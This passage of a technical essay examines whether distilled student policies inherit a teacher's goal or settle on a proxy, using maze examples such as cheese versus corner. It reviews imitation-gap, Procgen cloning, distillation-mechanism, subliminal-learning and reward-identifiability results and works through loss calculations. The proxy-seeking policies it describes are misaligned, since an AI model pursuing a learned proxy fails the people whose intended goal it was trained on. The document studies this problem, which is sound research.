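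Repeating the last move is much less useful in a maze than in the car. If a teacher turns five times on a 20-step route, it correctly predicts 14 of the 19 moves after the first, or 74%. A student that receives one still picture, or the three grids of Cheese in the Corner, usually cannot tell what its last move was. The risk that a student learns to repeat itself is greater if it has memory, and greatest in CoinRun, where the teacher's last move was so often "right". A student that repeats its last move there would also be easy to mistake for one that had inherited the goal of moving right.

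### When the teacher sees more than the student

Even a perfect learner will fail to imitate a teacher whose choices depend on information it lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. Write $f(s)$ for the part of a state $s$ that the student can see. If the student fits the teacher as well as it can, its policy when it sees $o$ is

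$$\pi_S(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(a\mid s)\,\big|\,f(s)=o\big]$$

The student averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. Suppose a corridor runs ten squares to either side of the start, with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks there in 10 steps. The student sees only one square in each direction, and in its recordings the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time. The student therefore picks a direction at random at every step until an end comes into view, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. With the same view, it could average 19 steps by walking towards one end and turning back if the goal wasn't there, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

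The averaged policy can score worse than one learned without the teacher. In a game called Poisoned Doors, one unlocked door hides a reward of 2 and the other unlocked doors hide a penalty of 2. A locked door always gives a reward of 1, but the student must learn its code. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. Students that only imitated this teacher opened unlocked doors at random and scored −0.59 on average. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and Weihs and colleagues' method, which switches to learning from reward wherever the student cannot reproduce the teacher's choice, scored 1.

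In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, where teachers and students could see different distances, students learned best from teachers whose range of view was closest to their own. Giving both mice the same picture therefore removes mismatched views as a cause of failure. Giving the student a smaller or cropped picture could bring the mismatch back, and the student would then wander for reasons unrelated to goals.

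### What a surface copier would do in new mazes

A student that has copied only surface behaviour should follow the teacher's moves while the maze looks familiar and fail when it doesn't. It might walk into a wall, shuttle between two squares, or repeat a route that led to the corner in a similar maze. This would be a capability failure, and the student should score badly on reaching either the cheese or the corner.

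A student that copies surface behaviour should also fail in new mazes that have the cheese in the corner, because the layout of the walls is unfamiliar. A student with the wrong goal would do well in those mazes and ignore the cheese only when it was elsewhere. So an experimenter can test for surface copying before moving the cheese. This test would miss a student that could handle new walls but was confused by cheese in the middle of the maze, since that student would lose its way only in distinguishing levels. However, it would reach the corner less often in those levels than a student that pursued the proxy.

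### Cloned policies on unseen levels

The main objection to the view that students copy surface behaviour is that memorised routes are of little use in generated levels. Cloned students solve some mazes they have never seen, so they must have learned something more general.

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained teachers by reinforcement learning on 200 levels of each of 16 Procgen games, recorded a million steps of play per game, cloned students from the recordings, and tested the students on new levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also reports scores for cloned policies on unseen levels of some of these games. In the three games below, finishing a level earns 10 points. Heist is a maze in which the agent must collect coloured keys and open locks to reach a gem.

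| Game | Training levels, Mediratta and colleagues | Unseen levels, Mediratta and colleagues | Unseen levels, *Imagined Autocurricula* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 5.31 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 4.46 | 4.03 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 2.10 |

These scores support the reply less than they seem to. The best result is in CoinRun, where an agent can get far by running right and jumping over obstacles, so a habit could account for much of it. In Maze, where no simple habit suffices, the students solved 90% of the training levels and about 45% of the new ones. Even the 45% on new levels may not reflect much skill at navigation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for generalising to new levels of Maze and Heist had until recently improved only slightly on a random walk.

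Averaged over all the games, the students also did worse on new levels than the reward-trained agents. Students built on transformers, a type of network that here took a stretch of past play as input, often did even worse. In the game Miner, they scored nearly as well as ordinary clones on training levels (11.10 against 12.36) but far worse on new ones (1.53 against 7.85). The copycat problem would produce this pattern, but the networks also differed in other ways.

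When Mediratta and colleagues kept the recordings at a million steps but drew them from more levels, up to 100,000, the cloned students scored substantially higher on new levels. Recording ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels made little difference. Experimenters can generate as many levels as they want in a toy environment, so the scores in the table are probably a poor guide to what a student could do with more varied recordings.

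The teacher's behaviour in those levels also matters. Zisselman and colleagues had 20 volunteers play 200 levels of Maze and Heist twice, once normally and once "blindfolded", with everything hidden except the squares around the player. The students always received the full picture, so they had more information than their blindfolded teachers, which is the reverse of the imitation gap. The blindfolded players had to explore, and in Maze they averaged 51.6 steps per level, compared with 28.6 when they played normally.

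In both games, the two kinds of student did about equally well on the training levels, but students of blindfolded players did better on new ones. In a version of the Maze experiment with recordings from 100 levels, they scored 6.37 on new levels, compared with 3.35 for students of ordinary players. Students given more than twice as many ordinary recordings, with slightly more steps in total, reached only 3.65, so the extra steps in the blindfolded players' recordings don't explain the difference.

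Zisselman and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the student's shortfall in new levels. The bound includes a term that grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of levels demonstrated and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on information about the particular level. Halving $I$ therefore reduces this term as much as doubling $m$. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since players who explore take wrong turns and come back from them, so their recordings show how to recover, which recordings of shortest routes almost never do.

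Neither study involved a proxy goal, so the scores are evidence about skill and don't show what a student would pursue if two targets no longer coincided. The same cloning loss gave very different results with different recordings, so the loss alone doesn't account for poor performance in new mazes. A well-trained mouse resembles the ordinary players more than the blindfolded ones, because it sees the whole maze and takes short routes. A student cloned from the mouse's runs in a few hundred mazes may well copy only surface behaviour. That is much less likely if the recordings come from many thousands of mazes, or if the teacher also labels the squares that the student strays into.

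## The view that students settle on a goal of their own

Many varied recordings may teach a student to find its way through new mazes, but if the cheese was always in the corner, the recordings don't determine whether the student will go to the cheese or the corner when the two are apart. On the view that students settle on a goal of their own, where the student goes depends on its inductive bias, and the teacher's goal influences the student only through the moves it produced. The student may still end up with the teacher's goal, but only by coincidence.

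### Wrong goals learned from examples

Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary program that copies a person's choices and gets her goal wrong. Alice wants the program to book her flights, and it learns from two flights that she chose in the past. It describes every flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then searches for weights $c$, $s$ and $n$ on these features under which Alice's choices score highest. She once took a direct night flight costing 7 units instead of a one-stop night flight costing 4 or a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her other choice was similar. Any weights that satisfy these conditions fit both choices:

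$$3c\ge s,\qquad n\ge c+s,\qquad c+n\ge s$$

Alice's own weights for cost, stops and night flights are $-1$, $-5$ and $-3$, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. Both times she chose a flight, she took the only direct one on offer, so her choices revealed a lot about stops and little about cost or night flights. The weights $1$, $-5$ and $2$ also fit those choices, but they describe someone who likes high prices and night flights. The program happens to find these weights, and it then books the flight that Alice would like least.

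The same thing happened in an experiment with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt containing ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, such as $-3-f+q$. In every example, a computer asks for both values and then gives the answer. The model had only these examples and a short instruction to work from, with no reinforcement learning. They then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

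Gopher generalised correctly to one and three unknowns. When there were none, it produced a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering, although the instruction was to give the value once all the variables were known. If it had copied only the surface pattern of the examples, it would have produced two questions every time. Its behaviour fits the rule "ask for whatever is unknown, but ask at least once", which agrees with all ten examples but differs from the rule they were meant to illustrate.

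The examples were correct, so Gopher did not inherit this goal from a demonstrator. This shows that a goal can misgeneralize without reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about distillation, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights and Gopher had already learned a lot about conversations from other text.

### Which cue a student learns

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested the question with teacher and student networks, though on classification tasks instead of games. They start from a definition of what a network relies on. Let $z$ be the list of variables from which a program generates an input $g(z)$, and let $f$ be the network. The network uses *mechanism* $I$, a subset of those variables, on that input if

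$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{for every }z'\text{ with }z'_I=z_I$$

Changing the other variables doesn't affect the output as long as those in $I$ keep their values. In a maze, the variables might be the walls, the mouse's position and the cheese's position. A pure corner-seeker uses only the walls and the mouse's position, because moving the cheese never changes what it does. A cheese-seeker uses all three. The corner-seeker also satisfies the definition if $I$ contains all three, so the comparison makes sense only for the smallest set that works.

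Wu and colleagues count distillation as successful if the student and teacher respond to such changes in the same way. This is close to a test of whether the student inherited the teacher's goal.

The image task used by Wu and colleagues has up to three clues to the right label: a photograph of an object from one of ten categories, an attached picture of a garment whose category number matches the object's, and a box of random pixels whose position in the photograph depends on the label. A dataset can contain any one, two or three of these clues, which makes seven kinds of dataset. They paired every kind of teacher dataset with every kind of student dataset, 49 combinations in all, and tested each student on all seven kinds. Teacher and student had the same network design, and the students were trained only on the teacher's output probabilities, without the true labels.

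With this standard form of distillation, the students showed a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on whichever clue gives the simplest solution. When both datasets contained the box, students learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and relied less on the photograph. But the teachers had the same bias, so this result is equally consistent with the students having inherited it.

Students that learned something their teacher had not are better evidence. If the teacher had trained with the box and the student's pictures contained both the box and a matching garment, the student could learn to use the garment. The teacher used the box to label the pictures correctly, and those labels were enough to teach the student about garments. A corner-seeking teacher could similarly train a student to find cheese, because the teacher's moves in the training mazes also lead to the cheese.

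The other task uses strings of bits. The hard rule, which defines the label, takes the parity of a short stretch of the string, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Other bits determine which stretch counts. The easy rule takes the parity of a few bits in fixed positions. Wu and colleagues trained teachers on data in which only the hard rule worked. They then trained students on data in which the easy rule also gave the right answer for some fraction of the strings, and tested them on strings where it was useless.

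The students learned the hard rule whenever some training strings contradicted the easy one, although they took longer when such strings were rarer. When the easy rule always worked, the students never learned the hard rule, even though their teacher used it. This held for both a simple feedforward network and a small transformer.

If mazes work the same way, a cheese-seeking teacher that demonstrates only with the cheese in the corner will produce corner-seeking students, which have a wrong goal that the teacher never had. The parity result supports this view most directly, because the student followed the rule its own bias favoured even though the teacher's rule was different.

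How far this result carries over is uncertain. The hard rule was designed to be much harder than the easy one, whereas finding a piece of cheese may be only slightly harder than finding a corner. A small influence from the teacher, such as subliminal learning might provide, could matter more when the two goals are close in difficulty. Wu and colleagues also warn that their results depend on the kind of data and should not be considered general.

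### Losses that match more than the outputs

Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of making students rely on the same clues as their teachers. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lVert J_S(x)-J_T(x)\rVert^2$$

The matrices $J_S$ and $J_T$ measure how much the student's and teacher's output probabilities respond to a small change in each part of the input $x$. The student therefore learns something about how the teacher would behave on slightly different inputs. For a mouse, this might include whether the teacher's move depends on the pixels that show the cheese, even if the cheese is always in the corner.

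In the image task, the effect was subtle. Students matched their teachers somewhat better on clues found only in the teacher's data, and learned less from clues found only in their own data. In the parity task, students learned the hard rule faster but still needed some strings that contradicted the easy rule. This may be because the penalty concerns very small changes to the input, while parity depends on flipping a whole bit. Moving the cheese to another square is also a large change.

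*Contrastive distillation* trains the student so that its internal activity for a picture, just before the output layer, can be paired with the teacher's activity for the same picture. This method gave the closest match between the outputs of teacher and student. It also strongly reduced the students' use of the box when only one of the two datasets contained it.

The contrastive students' apparent resistance to the box came with a loss of around 40% in accuracy. Wu and colleagues stopped all training after a fixed number of passes through the data, and contrastive students learned more slowly. Some of the resistance may therefore be due only to their not having learned much yet. Longer training might restore the accuracy, but it might also bring back the reliance on the box.

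### Students that outdo their teachers

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) found that some students do better than their teachers on new levels, which should not happen if a student can acquire only what its teacher had. They trained teachers by reinforcement learning on ten levels of each of several Procgen games. They then trained newly initialised students to match the teachers' action probabilities in recorded states, and tested both on the full range of levels. The students did about as well as their teachers or better, and significantly better in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight.

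They attribute much of the improvement to *temporal-difference learning*, the usual way of training a critic. The critic moves its estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. To see what this does, suppose the critic keeps a separate estimate for every state, and split its errors into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number $\lambda$, close to 1 if the error changes smoothly from one state to the next and close to $-1$ if it flips back and forth. After training for a time $t$, the share of the error that remains is

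$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, 14% of an error with $\lambda=-1$ remains after one unit of time, compared with 99% of an error with $\lambda=1$. The critic therefore fits sharp differences between neighbouring states first and learns the broad pattern of values across states later. Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes a neural network towards memorising states separately, and the actor can be affected too when it shares a network with the critic. A new student imitates the finished policy, so it skips this phase.

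*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a related reason. A reinforcement-learning agent's training data keep changing as the agent improves, which probably makes the agent generalise worse. The method in this paper trains a new network from scratch on data from a fixed teacher. A student with the same architecture could copy the teacher's weights exactly, but the aim is for the new network to reach similar outputs through a better internal representation.

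Other experiments found no such advantage. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) distilled teachers for four Procgen games (CoinRun, Jumper, Miner and Ninja) into students of three sizes. The table gives the students' scores on unseen levels as a multiple of the teacher's score on those levels.

| Student's size | Imitation on the teacher's runs | Imitation on the student's runs | Imitation plus reward |
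|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the teacher | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Same as the teacher | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Larger than the teacher | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

Students that learned only by imitation did worse than their teachers at every size. These results do not necessarily contradict Lyle and colleagues, who found their clearest gains in five other games. Lyle and colleagues' teachers had also seen only ten levels, so they had probably memorised a good deal that the students could avoid memorising.

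Spigler also damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their weights. The damaged Procgen teachers scored 0.65 times as much as the originals, and larger students that imitated them scored 0.63 or 0.64. These students seem to have inherited their teachers' faults, which they could copy because a damaged teacher makes bad moves in the training levels too. A corner-seeking teacher's moves in those levels are faultless, so its students have no bad moves to copy.

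Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a student's success in new levels need not depend on how its teacher would behave there. Their theorem covers a group of $N$ students whose outputs are averaged. In simplified notation, with $J^*$ for the best possible return in the new levels and $J_S$ for the students' return, it gives with high probability

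$$J^*-J_S\le K\left(\kappa\,C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

The constants $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the environment, the networks and the data. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how well the training levels cover a set of symmetries, such as rotations, that relate old levels to new ones. The teacher must be optimal in the training levels but may be "arbitrarily bad anywhere else". Its behaviour elsewhere doesn't appear in the bound because the students never train on it.

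The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks and symmetries that leave the best action unchanged. The second assumption excludes the case that matters most here, moving the cheese away from the corner, which usually changes the best move.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated arm with two joints that has to reach a target. In training, the shoulder was at two, four or eight evenly spaced positions on a circle around the target, and in the test it could be anywhere on that circle. All the students scored about 1.17 in training. In the test, a single student scored 0.39 with two training positions, 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight. With four positions, averaging 10 students raised the test score to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98.

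They also used Four Rooms, a gridworld in which the agent must go through doorways to reach a goal square. The teacher scored 0.92 on its 200 training layouts and 0.74 on 200 new ones. With one of the distillation datasets, a single student scored 0.72 on the new layouts, about the same as the teacher, while ten students averaged together scored 0.84. Students also learned more when an exploring agent moved for up to 50 steps before the teacher took over, which gave them more varied examples, from places the teacher would rarely have reached by itself.

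Averaging results across students makes it harder to identify each student's goal. If six students out of ten favour the corner and four favour the cheese, the average may show only that students usually go to the corner, which would hide the disagreement. A study of inheritance should therefore test each student separately.

In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a student learned to balance a pendulum from several experts, each trained on a different level. Four levels were enough for the student to identify the variables that mattered and ignore misleading ones. With more levels, its average score on new levels reached that of the individual experts. Adding levels would not help in the same way if the cheese were in the corner in all of them, because the misleading variable would never vary.

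All these experiments test students on unseen levels, but none separates an intended goal from a proxy. A student might become better than its teacher at navigating new mazes and still head for the corner. The results do show that a student can learn from its teacher's behaviour yet generalise differently, which this view requires.

### Habits from before distillation

A student may also keep habits from earlier training. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) had a large language model solve mathematics problems with software tools, and trained smaller models to do the same. They compared how often each model called each tool, looking most closely at a student with 7 billion parameters.

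A student trained on the teacher's written solutions largely kept its earlier tool habits, and its average mathematics score rose only from 21.3% to 22.5%. Another copy of the same model, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers, reached 26.1%. Its tool use also moved closer to the teacher's, although the reward did not depend on which tools it used. A method that added rewards for using the same set of tools as the teacher and for calling them without errors produced the closest match to the teacher's tool use and the highest score, 28.6%.

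The imitation-trained student improved so little that it may not have learned enough for its habits to change. A preference for certain tools is also quite different from a goal, and a maze student that starts from random weights has no earlier habits to keep. But the result from reinforcement learning on correct answers is still relevant to toy environments, because it shows that a student can end up resembling its teacher when both have learned what works on the same kind of problem.

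### When teacher and student share a bias

On this view, a match between a teacher's goal and its student's may not be evidence of inheritance. The two often have the same architecture and learn from the same levels, so the bias that made the teacher seek corners may make the student seek them too.

A simple calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all networks trained in these mazes become corner-seekers and the rest become cheese-seekers, whether they learn from reward or by imitation, and that the teacher's goal has no influence on the student's. A randomly chosen teacher and its student still have the same goal with probability

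$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If a teacher and its student each become corner-seeking independently with probability $p$ = 0.9, their goals agree 82% of the time. If the experimenter deliberately chooses a corner-seeking teacher, its student agrees with it 90% of the time. An experimenter who found that nine out of ten students were corner-seeking might therefore report strong inheritance when there was none.

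The same objection makes it harder to confirm that students settle on goals of their own. When the teacher got its goal from a bias that the student shares, the student would behave the same way whether it inherited the goal or settled on it independently. To distinguish the two, experimenters need a teacher whose goal differs from the one the student's bias favours. Wu and colleagues had such a teacher in the parity experiment, because they trained it on data that ruled out the easy rule. In the maze, the equivalent is a teacher that trained with the cheese in many places and reliably goes to it.

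Imitation and reward training may also produce different biases, even in networks with the same design. If temporal-difference learning affects what a network represents, as Lyle and colleagues argue, a distilled student and a reward-trained one could favour different targets in the same mazes. Their theory gives no clear reason to expect the distilled student to favour the cheese, since a corner can be just as easy to represent smoothly.

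### What this view predicts in new mazes

If students settle on goals of their own, they should, unlike surface copiers, be competent in new mazes, even when the cheese has moved. They should head for whichever target their bias favours. If the cheese is in the corner in every demonstration, students of a cheese-seeking teacher should therefore go to the corner as often as students of a corner-seeking teacher. Comparing the two groups of students would test this prediction.

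If this view is right, changing the student should affect its goal more than changing the teacher does. In Cheese on a Dish, extra dish grids drew reward-trained mice to the dish. Students with many of these grids should therefore go to the dish too, and students with only one should go to the cheese more often, even if both groups learn from the same recordings. Students that differ only in their random seeds may also go to different targets, particularly if their bias towards one target is weak.

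The teacher's goal should start to matter once the demonstrations include distinguishing levels, because the other goal no longer explains all the teacher's moves. The parity students learned the hard rule even when only a small share of examples required it, if they trained long enough. A student of a cheese-seeking teacher might therefore start going to the cheese after seeing relatively few mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If the teacher sought the corner instead, its moves in those mazes would give the student evidence for that goal.

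## What demonstrations and rewards reveal about the two goals

A teacher's goal can influence its student through the recorded moves only if a teacher with another goal would have moved differently somewhere in the recordings. A reward for cheese doesn't have this limit, because it doesn't depend on what the teacher was pursuing. The three views differ mainly on how much of the teacher's goal reaches the student, and by what route.

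### Two teachers, one recording

Suppose one teacher seeks the cheese, another seeks the corner, and both play the same mazes with the cheese always in the corner. If they make the same move in every state they reach, they leave identical recordings. Write $D$ for a recording, $\omega$ for all the random choices in the student's training, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples, and $A$ for the training procedure. The student is then $A(D,\omega)$, and since the two recordings are the same,

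$$A(D_{\text{cheese}},\omega)=A(D_{\text{corner}},\omega)\quad\text{for every }\omega$$

Each random seed produces the same student whichever teacher made the recording. If 70% of the corner-seeker's students go to the corner in new mazes, 70% of the cheese-seeker's students will too. This follows from logic rather than measurement, and a larger network or longer training would not change it.

The conclusion weakens gradually as distinguishing levels enter the recordings. If a program draws $n$ levels, each distinguishing with probability $\alpha$, and the teachers agree in all the others, the chance that the recordings differ at all is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. The share of corner-seekers among the two teachers' students can't differ by more than that:

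$$\big|P(\text{corner}\mid T_{\text{cheese}})-P(\text{corner}\mid T_{\text{corner}})\big|\le 1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

With 1,000 levels and $\alpha=0.0001$, the bound is 9.5 percentage points. With $\alpha=0.02$ it is almost 100 points, so it doesn't constrain anything.

Two trained networks will rarely produce exactly the same recording. An open 7-by-7 grid has 924 shortest routes between opposite corners, and one teacher may go up first where the other goes right first. Their students may then differ too. But going up first is evidence about the target only if corner-seekers do so more often than cheese-seekers.

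*Inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, has the same difficulty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless cases from harmful ones. A reward that is the same everywhere is a harmless case, which no data can rule out because it makes all behaviour optimal. In the harmful case, the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would call for different behaviour elsewhere, as with the cheese and the corner. Amin and Singh show that the right choice of environments removes this ambiguity, and that a few environments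 are enough in one of their settings.

For the mouse, the right environments for telling the two goals apart are mazes with the cheese away from the corner. But the result concerns what an ideal observer could infer, and a student network trained by gradient descent may not generalise in the way its recordings best support.

### Soft labels

When the cheese is in the corner, an idealised teacher's soft labels reveal no more about its goal than its moves do. Suppose the teacher chooses each move with a probability that depends only on the return it expects after that move. Reaching the corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the level under either goal, so each move from each square has the same expected return under both goals. Teachers with either goal therefore produce the same soft labels.

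In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that probabilities of this kind can reveal the reward up to a constant. Their proof applies to agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, and it requires demonstrations either from sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors. But even perfect recovery would only show that the top-right square is rewarded, since the cheese has never been anywhere else. It would not show what is rewarded when the cheese is somewhere else.

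Trained networks are not ideal, and their small probabilities may contain traces of how they work. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this with teachers that had memorised random labels, so no general rule connected the examples. In one test, a small network memorised one of three labels for each point on a plane. Students then trained on 60% of the points. Those given only the labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, roughly chance, while those given the teacher's probabilities got about 50%.

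How much leaks depends on the *temperature*, a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Raw scores of 6, 2, 0 and 0 for four moves give probabilities of 0.977, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.002 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10 they give 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20, so the second choice is much easier to detect.

Behrens and Zdeborová found the same dependence in small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Some teachers had memorised their examples without yet learning to add. At a temperature of 10, students of such a teacher could recover memorised examples that had been withheld from them, sometimes perfectly, but like the teacher, they failed on sums outside its training set. At 0.1, where the labels were close to plain answers, the students' performance no longer depended on the teacher, and some learned to add although their teacher could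 not. In these tasks, soft labels made students more like their teacher, including in its failure, than nearly hard labels did.

This probably would not carry over fully to a goal. The held-out points came from the same distribution as the students' training points. In Cheese in the Corner, the grid that marks the cheese has the same single square filled at every step of training, so no label at any temperature shows how the teacher responds when a different square is filled. The labels could at most contain indirect clues, for instance if a corner-seeking network is less certain than a cheese-seeking one in some parts of the maze.

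### States off the teacher's path

On-policy distillation adds nothing for ideal teachers in the corner maze, because both recommend the corner from every square.

It could add a good deal in other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify a level by the returns of policies from its starting position, so two teachers may agree along their whole usual route but disagree in situations that neither would reach. In Monster Gridworld, for instance, the teacher's labels will distinguish the two goals if the student ever reaches a board with no monsters left.

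Whether the teacher or the student generates the states can also affect how much incidental behaviour passes on. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports a test in which a 3-billion-parameter language model, the teacher, was told to answer science questions only in Spanish. Students with 1.5 billion parameters picked up the Spanish in most set-ups, but not when they trained on their own answers with reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). Spanish did transfer when they trained on the teacher's answers with the same divergence.

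A likely reason is that this loss weights each possible word by the student's probability of producing it. A student that almost never begins a sentence in Spanish gets almost no signal about Spanish sentences. This should matter less in a maze, where an untrained student tries all four moves often. Still, on-policy distillation may not always copy more of the teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues found a closer match in gridworlds, but they compared moves, not habits that the student might never begin to show.

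### A shared start

Starting weights are the remaining route, and they can work in two ways. With soft labels, the theorem on subliminal learning guarantees that one small training step pulls the student towards the teacher if both networks started from the same weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that this pull stayed weak but positive over many steps in a digit-recognition task. That task is very different from a maze. In its standard form, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes, the student trains on images of pure noise and copies only outputs that played no part in the teacher's training.

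The student could also end up with the teacher's wrong goal without any transmission, if it starts from the teacher's own initial weights. The argument from identical recordings assumed that the student's random choices are independent of the teacher, which is not true in this case. Whatever in those weights inclined the teacher towards the corner may incline the student towards it too, even if the student trains on plain actions that fit both goals.

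### Counting the telling moves

Distinguishing levels are the most direct route, because the two teachers visibly do different things there. A small calculation shows how strong the evidence is. Take an open grid of 7 by 7 squares in which the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. A deterministic corner-seeking teacher reaches the top right in 12 moves, and a program records 1,000 levels, or 12,000 moves. The cheese is in the corner in 980 of them, and there a cheese-seeker that breaks ties in the same way would have made exactly the same moves. In the other 20 levels, which are 2% of the total, suppose that a cheese-seeker would have chosen differently on half of the recorded moves. The number of moves that tell the goals apart is

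$$1000\times 0.02\times 12\times\tfrac12=120$$

Now compare two students that have both learned to navigate. Each gives 0.95 to the move it prefers and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three. On the 11,880 ordinary moves they have the same loss, 0.051. On a telling move the corner-seeking student again has a loss of 0.051, but the cheese-seeking student has given the teacher's move only 0.0167. Its extra loss is

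$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05/3}=\ln 57\approx 4.04$$

The cheese-seeking student's average loss is 0.092 nats per recorded move, compared with 0.051 for the corner-seeking student. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Over 120 moves that distinguish the two goals, the cheese-seeking student's extra loss totals 485 nats, or 0.04 per recorded move.

Whether 0.04 is a lot depends on how the student learns. An ideal statistician would find it overwhelming. The six telling moves in a single distinguishing level provide 24 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds of the corner over the cheese by about 34 billion. Two telling moves would be enough to outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the cheese.

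A network trained by gradient descent responds to the slope of the loss instead. The push toward the teacher's move, measured on the network's raw score for that move, is 1 minus the probability the student gives the move. This push is 0.98 on a telling move and 0.05 on an ordinary one. Telling moves are only 1% of the data but produce about a sixth of the total push, so a cheese-seeking student would be under steady pressure to change.

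The student could respond by memorising the 20 unusual levels instead of becoming a corner-seeker. It could also become less confident whenever the cheese is away from the corner. Giving its preferred move a probability of only 0.5 in those levels would cut the extra loss from 0.040 to 0.024 while still preferring the cheese. The calculation gives the size of the incentive, but only an experiment can show how a real student responds to it. The nearest evidence comes from the parity task, where students eventually learned their teacher's harder rule if even a small share of the examples required it.

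The figure of 120 also depends on when recording stops. Cheese in the Corner has a 128-step limit, so a corner-seeking teacher that reaches the corner after 12 moves and finds no cheese may spend the other 116 steps pushing against the wall. If the program records those steps too, the 20 distinguishing levels contribute another 2,320 telling moves, and the telling share of the data rises from 1% to 17%. So two experiments with the same $\alpha$ could reveal very different amounts about the teacher's goal.

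### What rare levels cost under reward

A reward-trained mouse faces a different incentive in the same levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse it with two theorems. They scale the reward so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that training finds some policy within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, without specifying which one. With $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ for the mix of training levels, such a policy satisfies

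$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

Their Theorem 1 shows that if distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ of training, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in the test levels but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Here $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels in the test, and $C$ is the amount by which pursuing the proxy can reduce that return in each.

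The proof constructs such a policy. It is optimal for the proxy in every level, but in distinguishing levels it behaves in a way that is bad for the intended goal. In non-distinguishing levels it loses no intended return, by definition. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole return, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In the test it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.9$, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.81 in the test.

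This shows that training may produce a proxy-seeker. The theorem doesn't predict how often, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out inductive bias.

The same reasoning applies to cloning, although their theorem does not cover it. In the 7-by-7 grid, a training run that tolerates an extra loss of 0.04 nats per move could produce a student that seeks the cheese even though its teacher seeks the corner. However, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 1 per level, while the cloning loss has no upper limit. If the student gives its preferred move a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the extra loss on each move that distinguishes the two goals doubles to 8.0 nats.

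### Training on the levels that hurt most

Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, based on *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary can pick whatever mix of levels gives the current policy the most regret, while the policy learns to keep that maximum as low as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable maximum regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the test levels, however rare those levels were in the original mix. Because the policy observes the whole maze, one policy could in principle be perfect in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any mix of levels,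 including the test mix.

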